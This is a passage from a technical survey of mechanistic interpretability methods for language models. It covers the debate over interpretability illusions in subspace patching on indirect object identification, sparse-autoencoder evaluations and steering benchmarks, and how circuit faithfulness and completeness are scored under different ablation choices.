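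They demonstrated this on indirect object identification (IOI), looking for the signal that the name-movers use to distinguish whether the correct name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find one direction in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the activation along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit. For each direction, they also separately tested the part that later computation uses and the part that it does not use.

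| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the part of that direction that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the part of that direction that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
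| Residual stream: the part that is ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

(For the residual stream, "read" means read by the queries of the three name-movers, since later layers taken together read every dimension.)

The MLP direction follows the pattern of the two-dimensional example. Swapping the activation along this direction removes nearly half the logit difference, while swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its ignored part. That part can't affect the output on its own, but it makes the step larger. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its ignored part.

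Makelov and colleagues also had independent evidence for the residual-stream direction. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name-movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS found, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the directions were evaluated on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Replacing the MLP block's weights with random matrices still yielded a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Random matrices have learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in a trained block is poor evidence that the block has learned anything about them.

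The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing did not identify. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction of the MLP's hidden activation. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the edits' success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that did not store the fact.

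### Is it an illusion?

The objection affected DAS most directly. Several researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion".

Their first argument is that the check for illusory directions also rejects good ones. They use a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had introduced, which copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

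h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part that doesn't affect the output, although it should be faithful because the third unit carries the number. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which contributes nothing because 2(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect the output. With a source of 5 and a base of 1, a swap along the full direction gives 5, as it should. Wu and colleagues get 1.8, or 20% of the intended change, when they use only the second part, so by this measure the most natural description of the network is an illusion.

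The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define their check as a swap along the line this vector spans, which means first rescaling it to length 1, and this brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled check, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. The toy network therefore shows neither that the check rejects good directions in GPT-2 nor that the check works.

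Real inputs produce activations that vary along some dimensions that affect later layers and some that don't, and training does not force the two kinds of variation to be separate. A direction that follows this variation will therefore usually have a component that doesn't affect later layers, so finding one is no reason to reject the direction. It is stronger evidence against a direction if its effect collapses when that component is removed, as happened in the MLP block but not in the residual stream.

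Wu and colleagues also dispute that the MLP direction had an effect worth explaining. It flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without any answers changing. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, a swap that lowers it to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so if swapping one removes half of the difference, swapping three together would reliably change the answer.

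The criticism of the factual-recall experiments is harder to answer. In those experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the source prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got flip rates of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They found that no single attention head in layer 8 contained a direction that could flip answers, but the attention output of the whole layer contained one that flipped about 48% of them. A sufficient direction for this signal therefore had to span several heads.

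Researchers still disagree about whether parts that cancel out belong to a mechanism. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along only the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes y to −1, and swapping along both diagonals leaves y at 0. One can therefore describe the activation as two channels that both carry the information and always cancel, instead of one ignored coordinate and one idle one. Makelov and colleagues concede that none of their experiments rules out this description. They find it implausible because it would apply to nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, including blocks with random weights. Wu and colleagues regard such channels as real structure that an interpretability method should find.

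The disagreement matters less for sufficiency than it seems, because the swap does show that the patched state is sufficient to change the output. It does not show that the model reaches the output that way on an ordinary input, which is usually what researchers want to know. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where information from earlier components cannot bypass the patch at that position, and looking for evidence besides the final output.

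### Testing sparse-autoencoder features both ways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) then applied separate tests of sufficiency and necessity to sparse autoencoders in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They again used IOI, because researchers already knew which components of GPT-2 small do the task and what information they carry.

To test sufficiency, Makelov and colleagues replaced each activation h with its reconstruction ĥ and measured how much of the logit difference remained. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the error, leaving

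average activation + (h − ĥ),

and compared the damage with that from ordinary mean ablation. If the autoencoder has captured everything relevant, the error contains nothing useful and the damage is as great as under mean ablation. If it has missed something, the error still carries it and part of the behaviour survives. The second test therefore measures whether the part that the autoencoder missed can do the task without it.

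The standard for comparison was a dictionary of features built by hand. Each prompt has three relevant attributes: the correct name, the repeated name and the order of the names. The feature for an attribute value, such as "the correct name is Mary", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three features to the overall average approximated its activation well, and the dictionary did well on both tests.

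Autoencoders trained on IOI sentences did clearly worse on both tests, though not disastrously. Most kept fewer than 25 latents active at a time and recovered more than 80% of the logit difference relative to mean ablation. Autoencoders trained on general web text did even worse. Their latents must cover every kind of text, and few concern this task. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune either kind of autoencoder thoroughly, so better training might narrow the gap.

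These tests insert or remove the whole reconstruction, so they cannot show whether any particular feature is sufficient. To test this, Makelov and colleagues tried to change one attribute by exchanging a few features. They took two prompts that differed in that attribute and looked for at most k features to subtract or add to bring the first prompt's activation as close as possible to the second's. They then checked how often the model's answer matched the one it gave when they replaced the whole first activation with the second.

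| Dictionary | Features exchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | One removed, one added | Above 80% agreement for name order and the correct name |
| Trained on IOI sentences | 2, 4 or 6 | Changes name order, and the correct name to a small extent |
| Trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Needed this many for a detectable effect |

(Changing the repeated name was a poor test, because the model's answer often matched without any edit.)

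The control was a set of autoencoders trained on IOI sentences with fixed, random feature directions. These controlled the model much worse than ordinary autoencoders trained on IOI sentences, but about as well as those trained on web text. So on this task, the features learned from web text were no better for making small edits than random directions in an autoencoder trained on IOI sentences.

Many of the features were nevertheless easy to interpret. Makelov and colleagues measured how well each feature's activity matched a simple description, such as the presence of a particular name in a particular position. They used the F₁ score, which is 1 for a perfect match. In the autoencoders trained on IOI sentences, keeping only features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. So the interpretable features together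 came closer to passing the sufficiency and necessity tests than a handful of them came to changing one attribute.

Makelov and colleagues also found two reasons why a single feature may fail even if the model does represent the concept. An autoencoder may split a concept with two values into many small features, each too weak to have the effect alone. It may also miss a concept that shares an activation with a stronger one. In the queries of one name-mover head, ablating either the correct name or the repeated name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the autoencoders found features for the correct names and few for the repeated names. When they artificially weakened the correct-name signal, more repeated-name features appeared. A failed insertion may therefore be due to the autoencoder's poor dictionary of features rather than to the model.

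### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature that is active whenever a text concerns music is a good detector of music, but adding it may not make a model write about music. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe detection as an association and steering as the effect of an intervention, and point out that the first is no evidence for the second. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the feature and the output, making them rise and fall together even if the feature has no effect on the output.

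The training examples can also mix concepts. Joshi and colleagues consider a kind of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. It can't learn separate directions for sentiment and topic if the two always change together within a pair. A detector based on the resulting sentiment direction would still seem accurate on similar texts, but adding that direction would change the topic too.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested how well methods detect concepts and steer models towards them, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents, and generated 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed it. In the detection test, a method had to distinguish texts that expressed the concept from texts that didn't, including some that used one of its words in a different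 sense. In the steering test, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

Simple directions such as the difference of averages detected concepts best. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, steered best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own latents. Only one method using internal directions came close to prompting and finetuning at steering, and Wu and colleagues had trained its direction to both detect and steer. The best detectors were not among the best at steering, so detecting a concept well does not guarantee steering well.

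*AxBench* doesn't show that the weaker directions were insufficient in every sense. A direction can increase the concept and still score low because the answer becomes less fluent or drifts from the instruction. The benchmark also matched latents to concepts using the latents' descriptions, which researchers generally write by looking at the texts that activate a latent.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed much of the problem to this way of choosing latents. They gave each latent an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text the model reads, and an output score, for how clearly it affects the text the model writes. Few latents scored highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods.

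If adding a latent with a high input score and a low output score fails to produce a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks a direction that produces it, since another latent may do so. A researcher who instead chooses latents by their effects can show that some latent is sufficient to produce the concept, but not that the latent that detects the concept is sufficient.

Adding a direction can also change a model's internal features with little or no change in its text. In one example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), adding a music direction raised the share of active autoencoder features related to music from 0% to 14.74%, although the model did not mention music before or after. In another, adding a "service" direction raised the share related to service from 4.41% to 15.91%, while the text, which already mentioned service, hardly changed. Some of this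 rise may be automatic, because adding a vector activates any feature whose encoder row points in a similar direction. The two examples are also selected illustrations, but they show why a test of sufficiency has to specify whether the behaviour is an internal change or a change in the text.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to *AxBench* with a supervised method for choosing and labelling latents. With this method, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard form of finetuning that trains a small number of additional weights. When they used only the parts of their method that rely on interpretability, the latents they chose still had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. So latents that detect a concept can sometimes also steer the model towards it, and better labels recover some of this connection.

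Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for good steering, contrary to earlier work. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that most steering studies have recorded when steering succeeds or fails without identifying the geometric properties of features that cause these outcomes. Until researchers can predict the outcome from a feature's geometry, they have to test each feature's sufficiency by adding it.

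## Faithfulness scores for a set of components

The keep-only test shows whether a proposed circuit can do the task alone. Patching a component or adding a direction doesn't show this, because the rest of the network keeps running. In the keep-only test, a researcher runs the model on the clean input while holding everything outside the circuit at a reference value, then compares the output with the full model's. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit.

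### Running a circuit alone

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe the test for a circuit made of edges in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They first run the model on the corrupted input and store its activations, then run it on the clean input. During the clean run, a component receives an earlier component's newly computed output if the edge between them is in the circuit, and its stored activation otherwise.

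Wang and colleagues had run their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in a similar way, but with whole attention heads and average activations. They calculated the averages separately for each sentence template, over sentences with three unrelated names, none of which was the right answer. The circuit's 26 heads, counted only at the token positions where they act, make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. They held every other combination at its average. The MLP blocks ran normally, so the test could show only that these heads are sufficient when the MLP blocks are intact.

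The keep-only test is usually stricter than denoising a whole circuit at once, although in both cases the circuit carries clean information and the rest of the network does not. Denoising the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit restored the answer because the neuron's stored activation already reflected the effects of earlier components. Under the keep-only test, the neuron computes its activation from the inputs it receives. If the head and the embeddings are outside the circuit, those inputs are at their reference values and the neuron does not activate.

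Denoising also lets later components outside the circuit contribute to its score. Suppose the neuron raised the logit of "Prize" only through a later head, and a researcher left that head out of the circuit. Denoising would still succeed, because the head would respond to the neuron's restored output. In the keep-only test, the head stays at its reference value, so the neuron's signal doesn't reach the logit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that clean information can likewise leave a denoised circuit through edges that don't belong to it. Components outside the circuit can occasionally lower the score instead, since a head that works against the right answer may also respond to the restored signal.

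They list four ways of testing a circuit with clean and corrupted activations:

| Input | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

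The keep-only test (third row) removes everything outside the circuit C, so C is sufficient exactly when this removal does no harm. One forward pass therefore measures both how well C works alone and how much the full model depends on the rest. Backup heads outside C can't compensate, because the researcher has fixed their outputs.

The identity does not imply that C is necessary, since either component of an OR gate is sufficient alone and so neither is necessary. To test whether C is necessary, a researcher has to ablate it and run everything else, which gives the removal score.

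### Turning the comparison into a number

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used the absolute difference between two averages. If F(M) is the full model's average logit difference on IOI sentences and F(C) is the circuit's, their score is

|F(M) − F(C)|,

where 0 is perfect. They got 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, and so described the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance.

This score averages over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 5.0 on one and 1.0 on the other. Both average 3.0, although the circuit is off by 2.0 on each prompt. Shi and colleagues instead take the absolute or squared error on each prompt before averaging, which gives 2.0 or 4.0 respectively in this example.

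An absolute difference has no fixed scale, since 0.46 would be a large error in a model whose logit difference was 0.5. Most recent work therefore uses a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, M is the full model, C is the circuit running alone and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The formula is the recovered fraction from single-component patching, but with the empty circuit as the baseline instead of the corrupted run. The two baselines are identical when every edge takes its reference value from the corrupted run.

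Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model and −0.5 in the empty circuit. A circuit that reaches 2.3 on its own has a ratio of 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The table adds three other possible circuits and the simpler percentage that ignores the empty circuit.

| Circuit's logit difference | Absolute difference from the model | Share of the model's value | Ratio f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.7 | 123% | 1.2 |
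| 2.3 | 0.7 | 77% | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | −17% | 0 |
| −1.2 | 4.2 | −40% | −0.2 |

A ratio above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. A ratio below 0 means the circuit does worse than one with no components, perhaps because it contains opposing heads without the heads they normally oppose. A circuit with a ratio of 1.2 performs better than one with a ratio of 0.8, but both are equally far from the full model's ratio of 1.

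The ratio becomes unstable when the full model and the empty circuit score nearly the same. If the full model scores 0.6 and the empty circuit scores 0.5, a circuit that scores 0.8 gets a ratio of 3. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) calculate the ratio for each prompt before averaging, and they warn that small gaps can inflate it. A single prompt with a small gap can therefore dominate the average.

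Logit differences compare only two tokens, so a circuit can match the model on them and still predict something quite different. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

KL = Σ p_M(t) log(p_M(t) / p_C(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t, and p_M and p_C are the probabilities from the model and the circuit. A score of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and there is no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.3, while the circuit gives them 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The logit difference is the same in both, because "Mary" is six times as probable as "John". Treating the other tokens as a single outcome, the KL divergence is about 0.25 nats (units of the natural logarithm). KL divergence is therefore stricter, but it also counts differences that have nothing to do with choosing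 between the names.

Accuracy is a cruder measure of how often the circuit gives the right answer, or the same answer as the model. A circuit that scores the correct name 0.1 above the wrong one on every prompt gets every answer right in a two-way choice, even if the model's margin is 3.0. Accuracy is therefore reasonable when the goal is a smaller network that performs the task, but it is a poor test of whether the circuit explains the model's confidence.

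A good score needs a comparison, because a large enough random circuit may also score well. Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of a chosen size and tested whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than, say, 90% of them. They concluded that published circuits are far from random subnetworks. They also used a much harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often across prompts. All four circuits they examined from trained transformers failed it, including the IOI circuit, while two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed. But the harder test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always falls short by a tiny amount fails as badly as a useless one.

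### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

A circuit-finding method usually ranks components by importance and keeps those above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the circuit and its score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score the ranking instead of one circuit. They take circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and calculate f for each. If Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, their two scores are

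CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. They approximate each integral by joining the measured points with straight lines. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is better when higher, and CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is best at 0.

A method whose circuits had a ratio of 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. If the ratio were 0.8 at every size, the CPR would be 0.8 and the CMD would still be 0.2. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the components that make a model do a task well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

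*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for ranking components accurately. If a method ranks components by the absolute size of their effects, strong opposing heads enter the circuit early and lower f. These heads belong to the model's algorithm, but a small circuit may not yet contain enough of the heads they oppose. CMD may therefore favour a method that adds the opposing heads late, even if it ranks their importance less accurately.

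To compare circuits made of whole components with circuits made of edges, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of a component's neurons, each of those edges counts as the same fraction of an edge. Methods that choose whole components do poorly partly because each component adds many edges to the count. The table gives some of the CMD scores. All the methods shown except the random ranking estimate effects from gradients. "Several steps" means that the method averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

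| Method and reference value during the search | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, several steps, corrupted run | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Edges, one step, mean | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Edges, one step, corrupted run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Edges, several steps, corrupted run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

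The random score of about 0.75 matches the score for circuits that recover nothing until they contain the entire model. The benchmark's straight-line rule gives 0.75 when f is 0 up to half the edges and 1 for all of them. Under the same rule, a method would score 0.15 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 10% of the edges and everything with 20% or more. A CMD of 0.15 or more is therefore weak evidence that any small circuit is sufficient. Scores of 0.01 to 0.03 are much stronger evidence because they leave little room for failure even at small sizes.

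All these scores come from testing the circuits with values from the corrupted run, whatever values the method used in its search. Mueller and colleagues expected this to favour methods that searched with corrupted-run values, and on IOI in GPT-2 small the one-step method did score better with them (0.03) than with means (0.29). But the order was reversed in a small model that they had trained to implement a known circuit, where the chance that the method ranked a true edge above a false one was 0.73 with corrupted-run values and 0.78 with means. This gap is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that part of the advantage on IOI comes from searching with the same values as the test.

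Researchers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1, but points out that heads and MLP blocks are much larger components than those in its other experiments.

### How the test affects the score

Miller and colleagues varied how they tested the published IOI circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at the positions outside the circuit.

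| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the reference activations over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Much higher |

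(With edge ablation, the difference between single sentences and averages was not statistically significant.)

Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the edge test at the specified positions matches their description most closely. But the circuit's median score on that test was well above 100%. If they had seen such scores, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

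The last change in the table is only to the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.85 / 2.05, or 90%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and the single figure of 87% doesn't show this.

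Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges with edge ablation, and respecting token positions if the circuit specifies them. The reference value is harder to choose because it partly determines what the task is. They show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, the program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about the position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge is unnecessary by this test. It becomes necessary if the activation is replaced with zero instead, because that destroys the information.

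Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that none of three search algorithms fully recovered it. But those algorithms searched by substituting activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to edges and compared their results with the circuit that such substitutions require, all three recovered it perfectly. Both circuits are correct, but under different definitions of the task, only one of which includes working out the position.

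The same question arises for IOI, where averages over sentences with three unrelated names remove the identity of the right name but preserve the information that a name should come next. They therefore test whether the circuit can choose the right name when the rest of the network already signals that the answer is a name. With zero ablation, the circuit must also produce that signal. Wang and colleagues avoided averages over ordinary IOI sentences because every such sentence repeats a name, and the averages would have preserved that information.

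### Choosing the most helpful constant

A circuit may fail because it lacks something the model needs or because the reference values disrupt it. Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing adds false information, for example by making the network treat the sentence as a different one or by combining activations that never occur together.

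To reduce spoofing, they replace a component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x))

Here M_A(x, a) is the model's output on input x when A has the value a, and L is a measure of how much that output differs from the full model's, such as KL divergence. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from A's average. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about which input the model received.

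No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses for the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The result covers zeros, means and activations from randomly chosen inputs. It does not cover activations from a corrupted prompt paired with the clean one, since these depend on the input and may still contain useful information about it.

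For single components on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was a median of 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 89% of that from ablation with paired corrupted prompts. This suggests that much of a component's apparent importance under the older methods comes from disruption caused by the ablation itself.

Li and Janson then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small under each kind of replacement. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits they found under optimal ablation had 32% lower KL divergence on IOI than those found with paired corrupted prompts, 62% lower than those with means, and 88% lower than those with resampled activations. The published IOI circuit also came closer to the best circuits found when they used optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the published one, whereas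 searches under the other methods found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that optimal ablation is the fairer test, since researchers had built the published circuit from a detailed study of what its heads do.

That argument assumes that the published circuit is nearly right. The optimal constants also contribute to the low loss, because gradient descent chooses them to reproduce the model's output on the task. A constant can't identify the correct name, but it can raise the probability of names in general, much as a steering direction might. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is set to the most helpful constants gradient descent can find. If the circuit performs badly even then, spoofing is a less likely explanation.

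### A circuit that fails with the wrong reference

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a case in which the reference value determined the whole result. The paper studies how a model learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. The prompt contains twelve sentences of two kinds, such as happy and unhappy ones, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

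An experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base kept 67 heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the experiment tested how the model reads the examples when it answers, but not how it stores them. When the replacements were averages over natural text, the margin for rare-word labels fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79, compared with −0.82 with no heads kept. The ratio formula therefore gives the circuit a score of 0.02.

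They then took the reference from prompts in the same set with the same pair of labels. They also added twelve heads found in later searches, bringing the total to 79 heads. The table compares the margins. The margins for matched prompts are calculated from the reported changes.

| Heads kept | Natural-text means: rare words | Natural-text means: symbols | Matched prompts: rare words | Matched prompts: symbols |
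|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.13 | +0.55 | +1.14 | +0.55 |
| Proposed circuit | −0.79 | −0.88 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.83 | −0.79 | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 | −0.81 | +0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao summarise the matched result as keeping about 60% of the margin. The ratio, which also accounts for the empty circuit, is 0.51 for rare words and 0.59 for symbols. The extra heads can't explain the whole change, because the empty circuit's margin also rose by about 1.0 nat for rare words and 0.7 nats for symbols.

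The natural-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task's prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads at once pushed the residual stream into a state that the late layers had never received. No choice of kept heads could then score well, so the test no longer distinguished good circuits from bad ones. The low score alone would not have revealed this problem, but comparing the proposed circuit with random and empty sets did.

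The prompts also had to share the same label pair. Gao and Gao's first version mixed prompts with different pairs, which shifted results by up to a nat in either direction. When the pair is fixed, the reference can preserve which two labels are available, leaving the circuit to select between them.

They later added 110 heads that mattered for labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". On the original kinds of label, the resulting 189 heads had a larger margin than the intact model, by 1.26 nats for rare words and 0.89 nats for symbols. Many of the heads left out normally oppose the most recent label, so removing them helped. With the same empty circuit as baseline, the ratio is about 2.3 for both kinds of label. The 189 heads can therefore do the task, but the smaller set, with ratios of 0.51 and 0.59, is closer to the model's actual behaviour.

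### Using a circuit on another version of the task

Even with a suitable reference, a faithfulness score covers only the prompts in the test. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how far such results carry over to other prompts. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule that links input to output. One IOI variant, for example, mentions three people instead of two. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 new prompts.

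A circuit transferred if it did as well on the second variant as that variant's own circuit, within the range of sampling noise. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
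| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which object is where. For example, given a prompt with a key in one box and a rose in another, the model must name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found from questions about the first object had a ratio of 0.93 on such questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model may use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence for this. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may only overlap. In entity binding, the circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their combined edges, and those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. Transfer also weakened as the positions got farther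 apart. This gradual change looks more like partly shared mechanisms than separate circuits. Limiting the circuits to 5% of the edges may also have excluded weaker edges that both positions need.

They also showed that a circuit with a high score can combine separate mechanisms for different tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. The resulting circuit was sufficient for both, scoring 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

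Kisako and colleagues made similar comparisons in five models. When they applied one task's circuit to another task, they transferred only the list of edges and computed all the activations from the new task's prompts. They also divided the result by the score of the new task's own circuit, so a score of 0.4 becomes 0.8 if the task's own circuit scores only 0.5. They therefore advise looking at the undivided scores as well.

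They found similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in number words, but different circuits when the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. The operation therefore mattered more than the wording for arithmetic. This fits the results of Rai and colleagues, who found at least one circuit that transferred in every arithmetic pair.

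## Completeness scores and missing backup components

A circuit can reproduce the full model's behaviour without containing everything the model could use to produce it. Researchers use completeness scores to look for such omissions, but "completeness" refers to three different measurements.

| What researchers call completeness | Best value | Does it test necessity? |
|---|---|---|
| How far circuit and model differ after the same components are removed from both | 0 | Only when the whole circuit is removed |
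| How much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed from the model | 0 | Yes, for the circuit as a whole |
| How much of an attribution graph's input comes from features | 1 | No |

### Removing the same components from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues required their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) to agree with the full model even after they damaged both in the same way. If K is any subset of the circuit C, and F is the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

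|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

Completeness under removal requires the incompleteness score to be small for every set K of removed components. In the OR gate, let F be 1 when the answer appears and 0 when it does not. The model M contains A and B, and the circuit contains only A. If K is empty, F is 1 for both the circuit and the model, so the incompleteness score is 0. If K = {A}, the circuit has nothing left and its F is 0, while the model still has B and its F is 1. The incompleteness score is then 1, the worst possible. Adding B to the circuit makes the incompleteness score 0 for every K.

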